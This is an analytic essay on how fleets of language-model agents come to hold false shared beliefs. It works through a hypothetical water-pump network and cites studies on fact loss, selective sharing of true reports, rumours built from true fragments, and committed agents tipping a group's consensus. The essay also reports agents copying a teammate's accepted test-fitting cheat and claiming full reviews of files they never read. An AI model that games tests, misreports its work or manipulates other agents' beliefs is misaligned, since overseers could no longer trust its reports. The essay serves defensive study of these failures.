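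The model mattered much more than the network. GPT-4.1, the oldest of the three models, kept more facts when every agent read every other agent, perhaps because each fact then had more chances of being repeated. For the two newer models, results differed between networks by at most three percentage points. The tree and the chain gave nearly identical results because, with four agents, the paper's rule for building a tree produces a chain. The experiment therefore compared only two network shapes, and four agents are too few to say much about a fleet of 120.

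The set-up also made the loss permanent when a fact dropped out of every post, because after the first post the prompt gave each agent its own previous post and those of its neighbours, but not its original facts. A fleet that kept the original reports in a shared record could look them up again. The labels are another weakness, since human annotators agreed with GPT-5's choice of critical facts only about 77% of the time. The results apply best to fleets whose agents work from one another's summaries, where the loss is large even with the newer models.

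Losing facts affected the groups' conclusions. In a separate test on uncontroversial disputes, Wan and colleagues used only cases that a single model judged correctly when it had all the facts. After discussion, the groups got 19.2% of these cases wrong. The agents also tended to retain the more general facts. GPT-5 judged that the facts retained by any agent, taken together, gave a misleading picture in 64.5% of the ethics cases and 58.4% of the news cases.

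The agents also came to agree with one another as the facts disappeared. In Zollman's model, disagreement protects a group because the agents who still disagree keep producing evidence. These agents could not gather new evidence, so disagreement could at best preserve what they already had. Telling them to be stubborn prolonged their disagreement but only slightly changed the share of facts they kept. Mixing GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 in one group helped more. The mixed groups kept 0.598 of the critical facts on the news set, compared with 0.357 for groups of different GPT versions.

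In 59% to 76% of cases, depending on the model and the network, a group's majority view after discussion matched the answer the underlying model gave when asked directly. Chance alone would produce a match half the time on a yes-or-no question, so the models' existing opinions account for only part of the agreement.

### One agent with a false report

Wan and colleagues also tested whether a group would correct a falsehood when its members jointly held enough true facts to do so. GPT-5 wrote a piece of misinformation for each news story. One agent, which the paper calls malicious, received the misinformation as its evidence and was assigned the opposite side of the question from the others. The others received true but incomplete facts. All the agents ran on GPT-4.1 and read one another's posts.

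After discussion, 58.9% of the groups' final outputs contained the misinformation, and 37.4% of the normal agents had included it in their own conclusions. Of the cases where the misinformation had entered early, only 12.6% ended with conclusions free of it. Yet GPT-4.1 identified all of these falsehoods when given the complete article. The group held the evidence that would have exposed the misinformation, but no single agent did, and the agents failed to combine it in discussion.

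The agent labeled "malicious" resembles a compliant agent that has read a planted report. Every agent in the experiment was told which side to take, and this one differed mainly in what it was given to read. The result is therefore directly relevant to the premise that an outsider can make a fleet's shared beliefs false.

The same test probably overstates how many more true facts the groups lost because of the false report. Wan and colleagues report that the groups kept 19.3% of critical facts with the malicious agent and 46.5% without it. But the 46.5% figure is for the complete network on the ethics set, and this test used news stories, for which the figure was 32.2%. If the news figure is the right comparison, the false report reduced the share of critical facts kept by about 13 percentage points, not 27.

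### Sixteen copies of one model

A group can also fail when its members receive all the evidence intact. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) tests groups of sixteen agents on a search task that Mason and Watts had earlier given to people. In each of fifteen rounds, every agent picks a cell on a 101-by-101 grid and receives its hidden score of up to 100. Each agent sees the full history of its own picks and those of three neighbours. The goal is to maximise total points.

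Mason and Watts compared eight networks in which each person had three links, but the average path between two people ranged from 2.20 to 3.87 steps. People earned more in the networks with shorter paths. To test whether this held for language models, He et al. placed copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, in the same eight networks.

With the standard prompt, the choice of network made no significant difference. Of 7,680 first picks, 7,677 were the exact centre of the grid, so the sixteen agents learned the score of a single cell and spent the next few rounds spreading out. When the researchers added one sentence telling the agents to choose their first cell at random, shorter paths did help. Each extra step in the average path lowered the score by about 1.4 points per pick, which made a difference of roughly 2.3 points between the best-connected and worst-connected networks.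 The added sentence itself raised the score by 9.4 points.

Even after a random start, the agents soon converged. They picked a cell close to a neighbour's previous choice 86% of the time, compared with 54% for people. By the last round they were typically only two or three cells apart, and the network no longer made a measurable difference. The agents also copied indiscriminately. The correlation between copying more and scoring higher was 0.69 among people but only 0.25 among agents with the standard prompt.

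This experiment doesn't test the Zollman effect directly. A cell's score never varies, so there are no unlucky results to spread, and counting total points rewards groups that find a good cell quickly. Sparse networks showed no advantage on the harder grids either. All the agents ran on one model with one basic prompt, and agents running on another model might not start at the centre.

The identical starting credences matter beyond this task, because Zollman's model gives each agent its own random one. Among twenty agents with evenly spread credences, the most optimistic starts at about 0.95 and would give up B only after seeing fifteen more failures than successes. Twenty copies of one model that had read the same briefing might all start at 0.6, and the whole group would give up B if every copy saw three more failures than successes.

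## How true reports alone can mislead a group

The groups in Zollman's model go wrong through bad luck, and those that Wan and colleagues tested did so by dropping facts. An outsider can cause the same result on purpose by choosing which honest reports the agents see.

Weatherall and colleagues built their model to study this kind of campaign. In 1954 a research committee set up by American tobacco companies sent a pamphlet to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers. It emphasized studies that happened to suit the industry and questioned the rest. Historians have documented the campaign in detail, but they can't easily separate its effect from that of the industry's political donations or the popularity of smoking. In a model, researchers can remove the propagandist, leave everything else unchanged, and compare the results.

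### Selective sharing

The model adds two kinds of participant to Zollman's scientists. Policy makers read results but produce none, and each starts with a random credence below 0.5 that B is better. A single propagandist sees every scientist's results, can reach every policy maker, and wants them to prefer A. Each round has four steps.

1. Every scientist who favours B tries it a fixed number of times and shares the result with neighbouring scientists.
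2. Each policy maker receives the results of the scientists it has links to, whichever way they point.
3. The propagandist collects every result in which B failed more often than it succeeded, and sends only these to all the policy makers.
4. Each policy maker updates by Bayes' rule on everything it has received.

The policy makers go wrong in step 4, when they treat the propagandist's reports as an ordinary sample of the research. Nobody lies at any step, and the scientists never hear from the propagandist.

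Weatherall and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of settings and recorded what the policy makers believed once every scientist was more than 99% sure of the truth. They excluded the runs in which the scientists went wrong, which were at most a tenth of the total. One combination matched the water network, with twenty scientists, ten trials per report and a 55% success rate for B. Without a propagandist, the policy makers' confidence in the truth lagged slightly behind the scientists'. When a propagandist was added, the policy makers ended up convinced that A was better, though less firmly if they had links to more scientists.

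### Sixteen reports out of twenty

Weatherall and colleagues compare the process to a tug of war, in which the scientists pull a policy maker's credence up and the propagandist pulls it down. The effects of the reports are easiest to add up in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, because each report then adds or subtracts a fixed amount whatever the policy maker already believes. A credence of 0.5 corresponds to log-odds of 0, and a credence of 0.98 to log-odds of about 4.

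A report of x successes in n trials changes an acting agent's log-odds by

(2x − n) × ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45)

The first factor is the surplus of successes over failures, and the second is about 0.20. Honest reports average 5.5 successes in ten trials, a surplus of one, so each one the agent reads directly adds about 0.20 on average.

On average, 26% of the twenty honest reports each round are unlucky, so the propagandist has about 5.2 to pass on. An average unlucky report has about 3.5 successes, with three more failures than successes, and subtracts about 0.61. Together the 5.2 reports subtract about 3.18.

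An acting agent that reads k reports directly and receives the propagandist's selection therefore moves by 0.20k − 3.18 per round on average. It has to read at least 16 of the 20 reports to drift towards the truth.

An agent linked to three testing agents falls far short of that. It loses about 2.57 a round. If it starts with a credence of 0.98 in B, one average round lowers that to 0.81 and a second lowers it to 0.24, so the agent switches its pump to A. During those two rounds, the testing agents ran 400 more trials, most of them successful.

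Even an agent that reads all twenty reports gains only about 0.84 a round, compared with 4.01 without a propagandist, so it learns about a fifth as fast. An agent that reads exactly 16 gains only 0.03 a round on average, while chance typically moves it by about 3.6 in either direction. An operator who wanted reliable beliefs would need agents to read well over 16 reports.

The worst feature for a fleet is that every acting agent receives the same selection. When undecided agents each read three random reports, 23% wrongly prefer A after a round. Adding a propagandist raises that share to nearly 90%. The three random reports differ from agent to agent, but the propagandist sends every agent the same unlucky ones, so the agents' errors are correlated.

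Part of this effect comes from double counting. If an acting agent reads an unlucky report directly and then receives it again from the propagandist, it updates twice. Weatherall and colleagues defend this as realistic because repeating evidence increases its impact on people. They also reran the simulations without double counting and found similar results, though the propagandist was less effective, especially against policy makers with links to many scientists. In the water network, an agent that recognised duplicates would need nine reports instead of 16.

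### What favours the propagandist

Weatherall and colleagues identify four conditions under which selective sharing works best:

- the difference between the two options is small
- each report rests on few trials
- many researchers are working on the problem
- each receiver consults few of them

The same log-odds sum shows how much each condition matters in the water network. In the rows that change B's success rate, the agents know how far apart the success rates of A and B are, but not which is higher.

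| Change to the water network | Unlucky reports per round | Reports an acting agent must read |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| B succeeds 51% of the time | 7.1 of 20 | Even 20 is too few |
| B succeeds 60% of the time | 3.3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| B succeeds 70% of the time | 0.9 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| 5 trials per report | 8.1 of 20 | Even 20 is too few |
| 20 trials per report | 5.0 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
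| 100 trials per report | 2.7 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| 40 testing agents | 10.5 of 40 | 32 of 40 |

The first two conditions are the ones under which Zollman's effect appears. A hard problem with small samples produces many misleading results, which the propagandist relies on. An attacker would have few such results to use if B succeeded 70% of the time.

Adding testing agents to make the fleet's beliefs more reliable can make acting agents easier to deceive. This happens if acting agents keep reading only three reports, because each new testing agent also supplies the propagandist with unlucky reports and adds about 0.16 to the downward pull per round. In a network with three testing agents, an acting agent that read all three would drift towards the truth, but adding a fourth whose reports it didn't read would make it drift away.

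The propagandist can also make slow agreement harmful. The long disagreements that help sparse networks in Zollman's model give the propagandist more rounds to work in. When Weatherall and colleagues gave B a 70% success rate and each scientist twenty trials, the policy makers did better if the scientists formed a cycle, which is slow to agree. At 55% and five trials, where the propagandist was winning, the policy makers did better if the scientists formed a complete network and agreed quickly. The water network never settles the matter because its testing agents keep testing no matter what they believe, so if an acting agent's belief moves away from the truth on average, it will keep doing so.

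### Biased production

In the second version of the model, which Weatherall and colleagues call biased production, the propagandist runs its own experiments. It tests B by the same honest method as the scientists but publishes only the results that favour A.

The best tactic is to run the smallest studies that readers will accept. Suppose an outsider can run fifty trials of setting B per round. A single study of all fifty would usually favour B and stay unpublished, so it would shift an acting agent's log-odds against B by only about 0.2 on average. Five studies of ten trials each would shift them by about 0.8. Fifty studies of one trial each would shift them by about 4.5, because the outsider could publish all the failures (22 or 23 on average) and none of the successes. Weatherall and colleagues give the extreme example of 1,000 single-trial studies, where publishing only the failures would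 make it look as if B had never worked. A single study of 1,000 trials would come out against B less than once in a thousand attempts.

When the propagandist runs its own studies instead of drawing on the scientists' results, more scientists always help the policy makers. This is one reason Weatherall and colleagues think selective sharing is often the better strategy for the propagandist, particularly when the research community is large and the problem is hard. In *Modeling How False Beliefs Spread*, O'Connor and Weatherall add that selective sharing costs less and hides the propagandist's influence. In the water network, an outsider running ten-trial studies would need 200 trials per round to match selective sharing, as many as all the testing agents run together.

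However, this comparison depends on how small a study can be, since about 35 single trials per round would have the same effect. The format of the fleet's own log also matters. If the testing agents recorded every trial as a separate entry, an outsider who controlled what others saw could pass on about ninety failures per round. The pull would rise from 3.18 to about 18, and reading every entry directly would offset only 4 of that. Pooling trials into larger reports would leave the outsider no separate failures to pass on.

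In a still subtler method, honest researchers both run the experiments and share the results. O'Connor and Weatherall describe Holman and Bruner's model of "industrial selection", in which a company funds scientists whose methods already tend to give the answer it wants. An outsider who could influence the water network's test schedule might give more trials to the agents that run tests at sites where B happens to work badly.

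### The fair journalist

A selection of true reports can mislead people even if whoever selects them has no motive to mislead. From 1949 to 1987, the Fairness Doctrine required American broadcasters to present controversial topics in a balanced way, and the tobacco industry used it to demand airtime. In their third version of the model, Weatherall and colleagues replace the propagandist with a journalist who follows such a rule. The policy makers get all their information from this journalist, who reports one randomly chosen result favouring A and one favouring B each round. If one side has no new result, the journalist repeats an old one.

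They compared this with a journalist who reports two results at random and one who reports everything. Fair reporting never improved the policy makers' beliefs, and in many settings it made them much less accurate. The policy makers still moved towards the truth whenever the scientists did, but slowly. (Weatherall and colleagues also tried a journalist who reports only surprising results. This sometimes led policy makers to the wrong theory, but the outcome depended so much on the sample size that they called it ambiguous.)

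In the water network, the average report in favour of B has a surplus of about 3.6 successes, and the average report against it has a surplus of about 3.0 failures. A balanced pair, with one report from each side, therefore adds only about 0.11 to an acting agent's log-odds. An undecided agent would reach a credence of 0.98 after one average round if it read all twenty reports, after ten rounds if it read two at random each round, and after 38 rounds if it read a balanced pair each round. An agent that reads only balanced pairs cannot see that about twice as many reports favour B as oppose it.

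An operator could easily build such a journalist into a fleet by telling a summarising agent to give both sides. Balanced evidence also swayed models in Usman's experiments with posts about remote work. When seven open models read a balanced set of 45 posts, their average recommendations moved by 0.12 to 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with reading no posts.

Search tools can also bias the selection of reports unintentionally, because they return documents that resemble the query. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) points out that a query based on a hypothesis often resembles the abstracts that support it more closely than records of null results, which tend to use different language. An acting agent that searched the log for "pressure loss under setting B" might get mostly unlucky reports. Agents can add to this bias themselves. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) describes how an early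 supporting document can lead a research agent to issue similar queries, open more results on the same side and stop before it finds any counterevidence. An attacker may therefore only need to introduce the initial bias.

### Where a fleet differs from the model

In a fleet, the propagandist is whoever controls which reports the acting agents see. The propagandist in the model has a lot of power, seeing every result and reaching every policy maker, but a fleet's propagandist can get both kinds of access through a single shared record.

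The policy makers always hear from some scientists directly, but a fleet that gets all its information from one store may receive no direct reports, in which case the upward pull is zero. Even agents with access to every report may not read them all. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs, and in most of the incomplete runs they either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. An operator who has told the acting agents to read all twenty reports shouldn't assume that they read even 16.

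The model fits worst where agents gather evidence as well as read it. Its policy makers never try B, but many agents in real fleets observe the results of their own actions. If each acting agent recorded ten trials of B from its own pump every round, it would gain another 0.20 per round, far too little to offset a pull of 3.18. An agent relying only on its own trials would need about 160 per round to offset that pull. If the acting agents also put their results in the shared record, the network would produce 120 reports per round instead of twenty, and the outsider could choose from about 31 unlucky ones. An acting agent would then have to read about 95 reports to offset them.

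The more serious difference is that a fleet of this kind can stop testing. In the model, the propagandist never influences the scientists, so good evidence keeps arriving. When the agents that act also do the testing, a propagandist can push the fleet into the trap that Zollman described. In a related model by Holman and Bruner, summarised by O'Connor and Weatherall, biased results reach the scientists themselves, and the community then generally fails to agree on the truth.

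Agents may also be poor at choosing informative tests. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) examined 6,596 experiments that agents ran before committing to a diagnosis of a fault. Only 24.1% could distinguish the true fault from an alternative, compared with 19.2% for experiments picked at random. Most agents came across distinguishing evidence anyway but barely used it. An agent's own testing is therefore a weaker safeguard than the arithmetic suggests, at least when the agent has to decide what to test.

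Finally, the model's policy makers follow Bayes' rule exactly. Language models deviate from it even when prompted to follow it, according to *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026). The threshold of 16 would stay the same if every update were too small by the same factor, but it would change if a language model gave more weight to bad news than to good news, or more weight to the first reports it read than to later ones.

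### Whether language models allow for selection

Everything so far assumes that the receivers take the propagandist's reports at face value. This mistake is called selection neglect, which *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) defines as updating on evidence while ignoring where it came from.

An acting agent that knew the propagandist's selection rule could draw a very different conclusion. If B were worse, about ten of the twenty reports each round would show more failures than successes, so an agent that received only five such reports should become more confident in B. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (2026) credits Grossman and Milgrom with the 1981 result that an informed party has to reveal everything if the other side is sceptical enough about silence.

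People vary in how well they make this correction. *Mislearning from Censored Data* (2018) describes an experiment by the economist Benjamin Enke in which subjects had to estimate the average of six signals without seeing all of them. Most subjects either ignored the missing signals completely or corrected for them completely.

A clean test for a language model would ask a question with a right answer, tell the model how someone chose its evidence, and compare its answer with the one Bayes' rule gives. Usman's experiments come closest. In one, seven open models received 45 posts about remote work, most of them on one side. Half of the runs began with a warning that an untrusted ranking system might have overrepresented one viewpoint and that the agent should "treat prevalence as unrepresentative and assess each claim on its merits".

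The warning made almost no difference. On the scale from 0 to 2, it reduced the effect of the selection by 0.025 on average, which was not statistically significant. One model, OLMo 3, improved noticeably, by 0.175, but its recommendations still moved by 0.84. Three of the seven models got worse or stayed about the same.

This looks like selection neglect, but readers may have been responding reasonably to the posts, which were arguments about office policy, not results of trials. A reader who assesses an argument on its merits, as instructed in the warning, can reasonably find it persuasive whoever selected it. The warning also left out which viewpoint the ranking favoured. A test with pump reports would distinguish the two explanations much better, because a report of four successes in ten is evidence only as part of a sample.

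Usman's results for the newer GPT-5.6 agents are also hard to interpret. Sets of five one-sided posts had a measurable effect on them, but the full sets of 45 had no significant effect. The agents may have treated the long one-sided sets as suspect, or fallen back on their existing opinions when they had more to read. Usman tested complete commercial agents, so the cause could lie in the model, its training or the software around it. The result suggests that the strong effects on small open models won't necessarily carry over to a fleet built on the best current ones.

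*Verification Required* (2026) describes *MixTalk*, a game between two language-model agents that is closer to the propagandist's situation. The sender decides which facts to state, and the receiver can pay to check some of them. The rules penalize the sender for a detected lie but not for an omission, so omission is the safer way to mislead. The game could be used to measure selection neglect by comparing the receiver's conclusions with those of a receiver that allows for what the sender left out.

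Other experiments show that language models lack caution about evidence more generally. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025) tested 24 models on medical evidence and found that, unlike human experts, they showed no scepticism towards studies with design flaws. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave models claims for which the evidence pointed both ways. Xu let them answer "conflicting", and explained that answer in detail in the prompt, with three examples. Four recent models still picked one side for 21% to 48% of 150 such claims. When Xu asked two of the models separately whether the evidence was mixed, they identified the conflict in about two thirds of the cases where they had picked one side.

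Xu's result is relevant because the models were given both sides and passed on only one, although nobody had selected the evidence for them. An acting agent that did this with the pump reports, and then posted its conclusion for others to read, would mislead them as the propagandist does, without being prompted to. The exact rates are uncertain because the labels for these claims come from an existing dataset, and Xu could not complete an independent check of them.

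### True fragments that suggest a rumour

Hu and colleagues, at the University of Liverpool and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, also misled language models with true reports. They took 1,090 rumours from Twitter discussions of six news events, including the Charlie Hebdo attack and the Germanwings crash. For each rumour, a group of cooperating agents picked true fragments from other posts about the event and arranged them so that the rumour seemed to follow, without ever presenting it as an established fact.

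A separate agent read the posts and reported what it thought had happened before seeing the rumour. It then had to decide whether the posts supported the rumour. In one case, posts about a café siege in Sydney mentioned hostages at the windows and, separately, a count of 13 people. The agent concluded that there were 13 hostages. In another, a police officer appeared early in the account of the Charlie Hebdo attack and was later reported dead. The agent concluded that he was the first victim.

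Twelve of the fourteen models accepted the rumour in more than 65% of runs. The exceptions were Claude 4.5 Haiku, at 42.4%, and Qwen2.5-3B, at 55.4%. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest rate, at 91.5%. The models rarely accepted the rumours before seeing any posts. In a separate check on 158 rumours, three open models rated the rumour true in 6% to 20% of cases without posts, and in 57% to 89% after reading the posts.

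The rumours include unverified claims as well as false ones, so an agent that accepts one has gone beyond its evidence but does not necessarily believe something false. The models are also old. Acceptance fell with each newer version of Anthropic's Haiku tested, from 91.5% to 76.7% and then 42.4%. The larger GPT-4.1 models accepted fewer rumours than the smaller ones, but among the Qwen2.5 models acceptance rose with size, from 55.4% for the smallest to 71.9% for the largest. It would be unwise to assume that a frontier model of late 2026 is immune or that it would accept two thirds of the rumours.

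When Hu and colleagues told two models to think step by step, one accepted 3 percentage points more of the rumours and the other 7. Majority votes and reviews by a judge didn't help much. Depending on the model family, the votes accepted between 59.6% and 75.0% of the rumours, and the judge accepted between 57.7% and 69.5%.

The attack that uses posts about Sydney exploits the agent's tendency to fill gaps. The posts contain no evidence that all 13 people were hostages. The agent supplies that connection itself, and it may keep doing so however many true posts it reads. The pump reports mislead through biased sampling instead. Each one is real evidence about B, but an acting agent goes wrong because it receives too many reports of one kind. It would recover if it could read all the others.

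Much of the effect came from how the fragments were arranged. For the Charlie Hebdo rumours, the full procedure achieved 77.0% acceptance, compared with 26.8% for a single agent with one prompt and access to the same evidence. Hu and colleagues also looked for the post that did most to make each rumour believable. Removing it changed the verdict from true to false in 15.5% of the misleading sets, compared with 4.8% for a post removed at random. But the effect of these posts depended on the story around them, since adding them to ordinary news reports didn't consistently make models believe the rumour.

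The water network is less vulnerable to this attack as long as its reports contain only two numbers. It would be more vulnerable if its shared record also held free text. An outsider could then bring together three true entries: pump 14 changed to B at two o'clock, pressure in the eastern district dropped ten minutes later, and the operator called out a repair crew. An acting agent might well conclude that B caused the drop, although no entry contains that claim.

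Hu and colleagues also built a monitor, called Grounded Monitor, to catch such conclusions. A language model classifies each post by whether, if accurate, it would establish the claim on its own, only make the claim plausible, count against it, or be irrelevant. The monitor raises an alarm if the posts together strongly support the claim but no single post establishes it. For the claim that an airport has closed, reports of delays and crowded terminals would trigger the alarm, and an official closure notice would prevent it.

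The alarm went off for 91.1% of the misleading sets and 4.4% of ordinary sets of posts about the same events. Hu and colleagues then tested whether a warning improved the agents' decisions on 158 rumours and 80 true claims, all presented with posts arranged in the same persuasive way. When the alarm went off, the agent received a warning that no post established the claim. It could also now answer "uncertain". Accuracy, which meant accepting true claims and not accepting rumours, rose by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points across four models and two versions of the test. The gains were larger with the original posts than with a version that used fictional names.

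These gains are less impressive than they look, because rumours made up two thirds of the claims and an agent that accepted no claims would have scored 66%. With the monitor, the four models scored between 68% and 77% on the version with fictional names, and each scored lower on the original. The monitor found a post that established the claim in only 39% of the sets about true claims, so it probably warned against many true claims as well. Much of the improvement could have come from agents becoming more reluctant to accept any claim, which the added option to answer "uncertain" would have encouraged.

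The monitor would be no use against selective sharing, because it checks for a single report that settles the question, and no ten-trial report can settle whether B is better than A. It would raise the same alarm for an acting agent that had read all twenty reports and correctly preferred B as for one that had read only the five unlucky ones.

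## How conformity can tip a group without new evidence

Selective sharing influences agents through reports about the pumps, but an acting agent might also look at what the other agents have decided. If the shared record lists every pump's setting and shows ninety of them running A, the agent may switch to A without reading anything new about B.

Following others can be good reasoning. Suppose an undecided acting agent learns only that another agent has read three random reports and chosen A. That choice is about 2.8 times as likely if B is the worse setting as if it is the better one, so it counts against B about as much as five surplus failures. Ten agents choosing A independently would be very strong evidence. If nine of them copied the first, their choices add no evidence and counting all ten is double counting, but the list of settings looks the same in both cases.

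Weatherall and O'Connor describe earlier models in which conformity helps a group and in which it misleads one. In Zollman's model, each agent had one private piece of evidence and shared only its opinion. The group often became more accurate when agents adopted the majority view of their neighbours, because this pooled independent evidence. But the economist Abhijit Banerjee showed in 1992 that people who reasonably follow earlier choices can all end up with the wrong option, even if most of them have private evidence against it. Economists call this an information cascade.

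### Agents that act against their own beliefs

Agents may also conform because they prefer to match their neighbours. Weatherall and O'Connor added this preference to Zollman's model. The agents still share results and update on them correctly, but they choose between A and B by a different sum:

value of A = estimated success rate of A + k × (neighbours who used A last round − neighbours who used B)

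The value of B has the same form with the letters swapped, and k is the strength of the preference for conformity. Suppose an acting agent knows that B holds pressure in 55% of trials and A in 50%. If it sees three other agents all running A, it will run A too once k exceeds about 0.008. If it sees all 99 others running A, a k of 0.0003 is enough.

Weatherall and O'Connor simulated groups of ten agents on random networks, with B succeeding 55% of the time. Without conformity, the whole group settled on B in 96% of runs. With the strength of conformity, k, at 0.1, it settled on B in 55% of runs and on A in 44%. With k at 1, all ten agents acted alike in 99% of runs but agreed about which option was better in only about 16%. In the rest, at least one agent was doing something it believed to be worse.

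The paper's historical example is Charles Maitland, an English physician of the early 1700s. He had overseen the variolation (deliberate mild infection to protect against smallpox) of a patient's son and knew that it worked, but he was reluctant to perform it in front of other English physicians. In the model, every member of a subgroup can likewise know that B is better but use A because they see the others using it.

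An acting agent that did this would break its rule to use the better setting, so it would no longer be compliant. An agent that took the other pumps' settings as evidence and came to believe A was better would still be compliant, even if its reasoning was poor. So it matters which of these happens when language models give in to a majority.

In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) asked four open models questions such as which city is the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, and had three scripted peers give a wrong answer, such as Rome, without anyone mentioning Spain. As each model gave its second answer, they used a tool that translates internal activity into words to check whether the original country was still present in that activity. Among the agents that gave in, that country appeared in the tool's top hundred words more often than an unrelated entity, by 85 percentage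 points in Qwen3.5-4B and by 22 and 24 points in two other models. In Llama 3.1 8B the difference was only 3 points, but it rose to 25 when the researchers hid the agent's own earlier answer.

So some agents that join a majority may be like Maitland. Ni and Zou call what they found a represented premise, not a belief. A model can represent "Spain" without concluding that Rome is wrong.

### When a group stays stuck against its own bias

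De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, measured how strongly language models follow a majority when given no evidence. They used nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions, from "gun control" and "gun rights" to "cats" and "dogs". In a typical run, fifty agents powered by the same model each hold one of the two opinions. At each step, the program picks one agent at random, shows it a list of the others' opinions under random names, and asks it to pick one of the two opinions to support. The agent neither gives nor sees reasons, and has no memory of its earlier view.

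The probability that the agent picks the first opinion closely followed one formula for almost all models and pairs:

P = ½[tanh β(m + h) + 1]

- m is the balance of opinion in the group. It is the number of agents holding the first opinion minus the number holding the second, divided by the total, so it runs from −1 to 1.
- h is the model's own bias, positive if it leans towards the first opinion.
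- β is the strength of conformity (and has nothing to do with the β in Zollman's model). At zero, the agent picks at random.
- tanh is an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between −1 and 1.

With β = 2 and h = 0.2, an agent in an evenly split group picks the opinion it leans towards 69% of the time. When everyone else holds the other opinion, it picks the one it leans towards only 4% of the time.

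The same formula predicts where the group settles. An agent that has just chosen contributes, on average, tanh β(m + h) to the balance of opinion. The balance therefore stops moving when

m = tanh β(m + h)

If β is 1 or less, the right-hand side never rises faster than m, so there is only one solution, on the side the agents lean towards. If β is above 1, there can be three. With β = 2 and h = 0.2, one solution has about 99% of agents on the favoured side and another has about 94% on the opposite side. The third lies between them and is a tipping point. If more than about 72% of agents hold the disfavoured opinion, the group moves to the 94% solution and stays there.

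A strong enough bias removes the trap. At the limit, the curve only just touches the line, which means that their slopes are equal:

β(1 − m²) = 1, so m² = 1 − 1/β

Call the positive root m_s = √(1 − 1/β). The trap lies on the side opposite to the bias, so put m = −m_s into the settling equation and solve for h. The group can stay stuck against its own bias only if β is above 1 and

|h| < m_s − artanh(m_s)/β

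where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 2, m_s is 0.707, artanh(0.707) is 0.881, and the limit is 0.707 − 0.441, or about 0.27. At that limit, an agent in an evenly split group would pick its favoured opinion 74% of the time. A population of such agents can still remain on the other side almost indefinitely.

More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell inside this region for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. De Marzo and colleagues tested the prediction by starting groups with 95% of agents on the disfavoured side. The calculated boundary correctly distinguished the groups that stayed there from those that returned to the favoured side. Larger models within the same family tended to conform more, and in groups of up to 500 agents the bias tended to weaken as the group grew. Rewording the prompt could move a pair across the boundary, so these percentages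 are less certain than the general pattern.

### Thirty-five agents that came and went

De Marzo and colleagues pushed a group into the trap using committed agents, which always state one view and never update. Fifty agents running Gemma 3 27B had settled on "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification". Thirty-five committed agents then joined and supported "biological sex classification". The fifty switched to that view and kept it after the 35 left. On renewable energy versus fossil fuels, where the model's bias is too strong for a trap, even 225 committed agents changed the group's view only while they were present.

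While they are in the group, committed agents count towards the majority that everyone sees. Let z be the number of committed agents per regular agent, and M the balance of opinion with both kinds included. If the committed agents oppose the group's bias, M settles where

M = tanh β(M + h) − z(1 + M)

Above a critical z, the solution on the favoured side disappears and the group must cross over. For β = 2 and h = 0.2, this takes about 40 committed agents per hundred regular ones; with no bias, it takes about 19. When the committed agents leave, the equation returns to its earlier form, but the group is now on the far side of the tipping point. The change persists even though no agent remembers anything, because each agent sees the others' current opinions, which the committed agents helped to create. De Marzo and colleagues report that for some pairs a committed minority of under 10% was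 enough.

### Why hubs matter

In those experiments every agent saw every other. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) placed committed agents on networks of 10,000 agents, where a few agents, called hubs, have far more links than the rest. The agents played the naming game, in which two linked agents meet, each says one of two words, and both score if the words match. Each agent remembers its last five meetings.

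Querying a language model for every meeting would have been too expensive. The researchers instead used tables from earlier work that give the probability of each word after every possible memory. The tables came from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4, which are old models by now. All the regular agents began with a settled word, and the committed agents always said the other one. The critical share is the smallest committed minority that overturned the settled word in at least half of 200 runs. These are the medians over models and word pairs:

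| Position of the committed agents | Most uneven network | More even network |
|---|---|---|
| Hubs | 3% | 6% |
| Random | 16% | 13% |
| Agents with few links | 35% | 15% |

The differences in the first column almost disappear if one counts links instead of agents. In the most uneven network, the average agent has 8.6 links, but the best-connected 2.5% have about 55 each. Each meeting has two participants, and committed agents fill about 16% of these places whether they are 3% of all agents placed at the hubs, 16% chosen at random, or 35% chosen from those with the fewest links. An attacker apparently needs a certain share of the places in meetings, and can get it with the fewest agents by using hubs.

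Results varied widely around the medians. In 15 cases, all with Llama, the population abandoned its settled word with no committed agents, and in 27 cases the word survived until at least 95% of the population was committed. The effect of having fewer links also differed between models. For Phi-4, overturning the population's preferred word took 29% committed agents when everyone could meet everyone, but 13% when each agent had four links. For Llama, it took 24% when everyone could meet everyone and 31% with four links. The Zollman effect, in which fewer links protect a group from an unlucky run of results, therefore does not predict how well a network resists committed agents.

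Chance matters less as the population grows. *Indirect tipping* (2026) tested groups of 100, 1,000 and 10,000, and as group size increased, the critical share settled down to the value predicted by a formula that ignores randomness. A fleet of 120 is near the small end of that range, where chance matters more.

### An accepted cheat in the shared record

Agents face no penalty for a wrong opinion or word. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether agents also follow one another when doing so breaks an explicit rule. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and report any task they couldn't complete as specified. Most experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

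When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, a shared record showed teammates' submitted code and automatically labelled it "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

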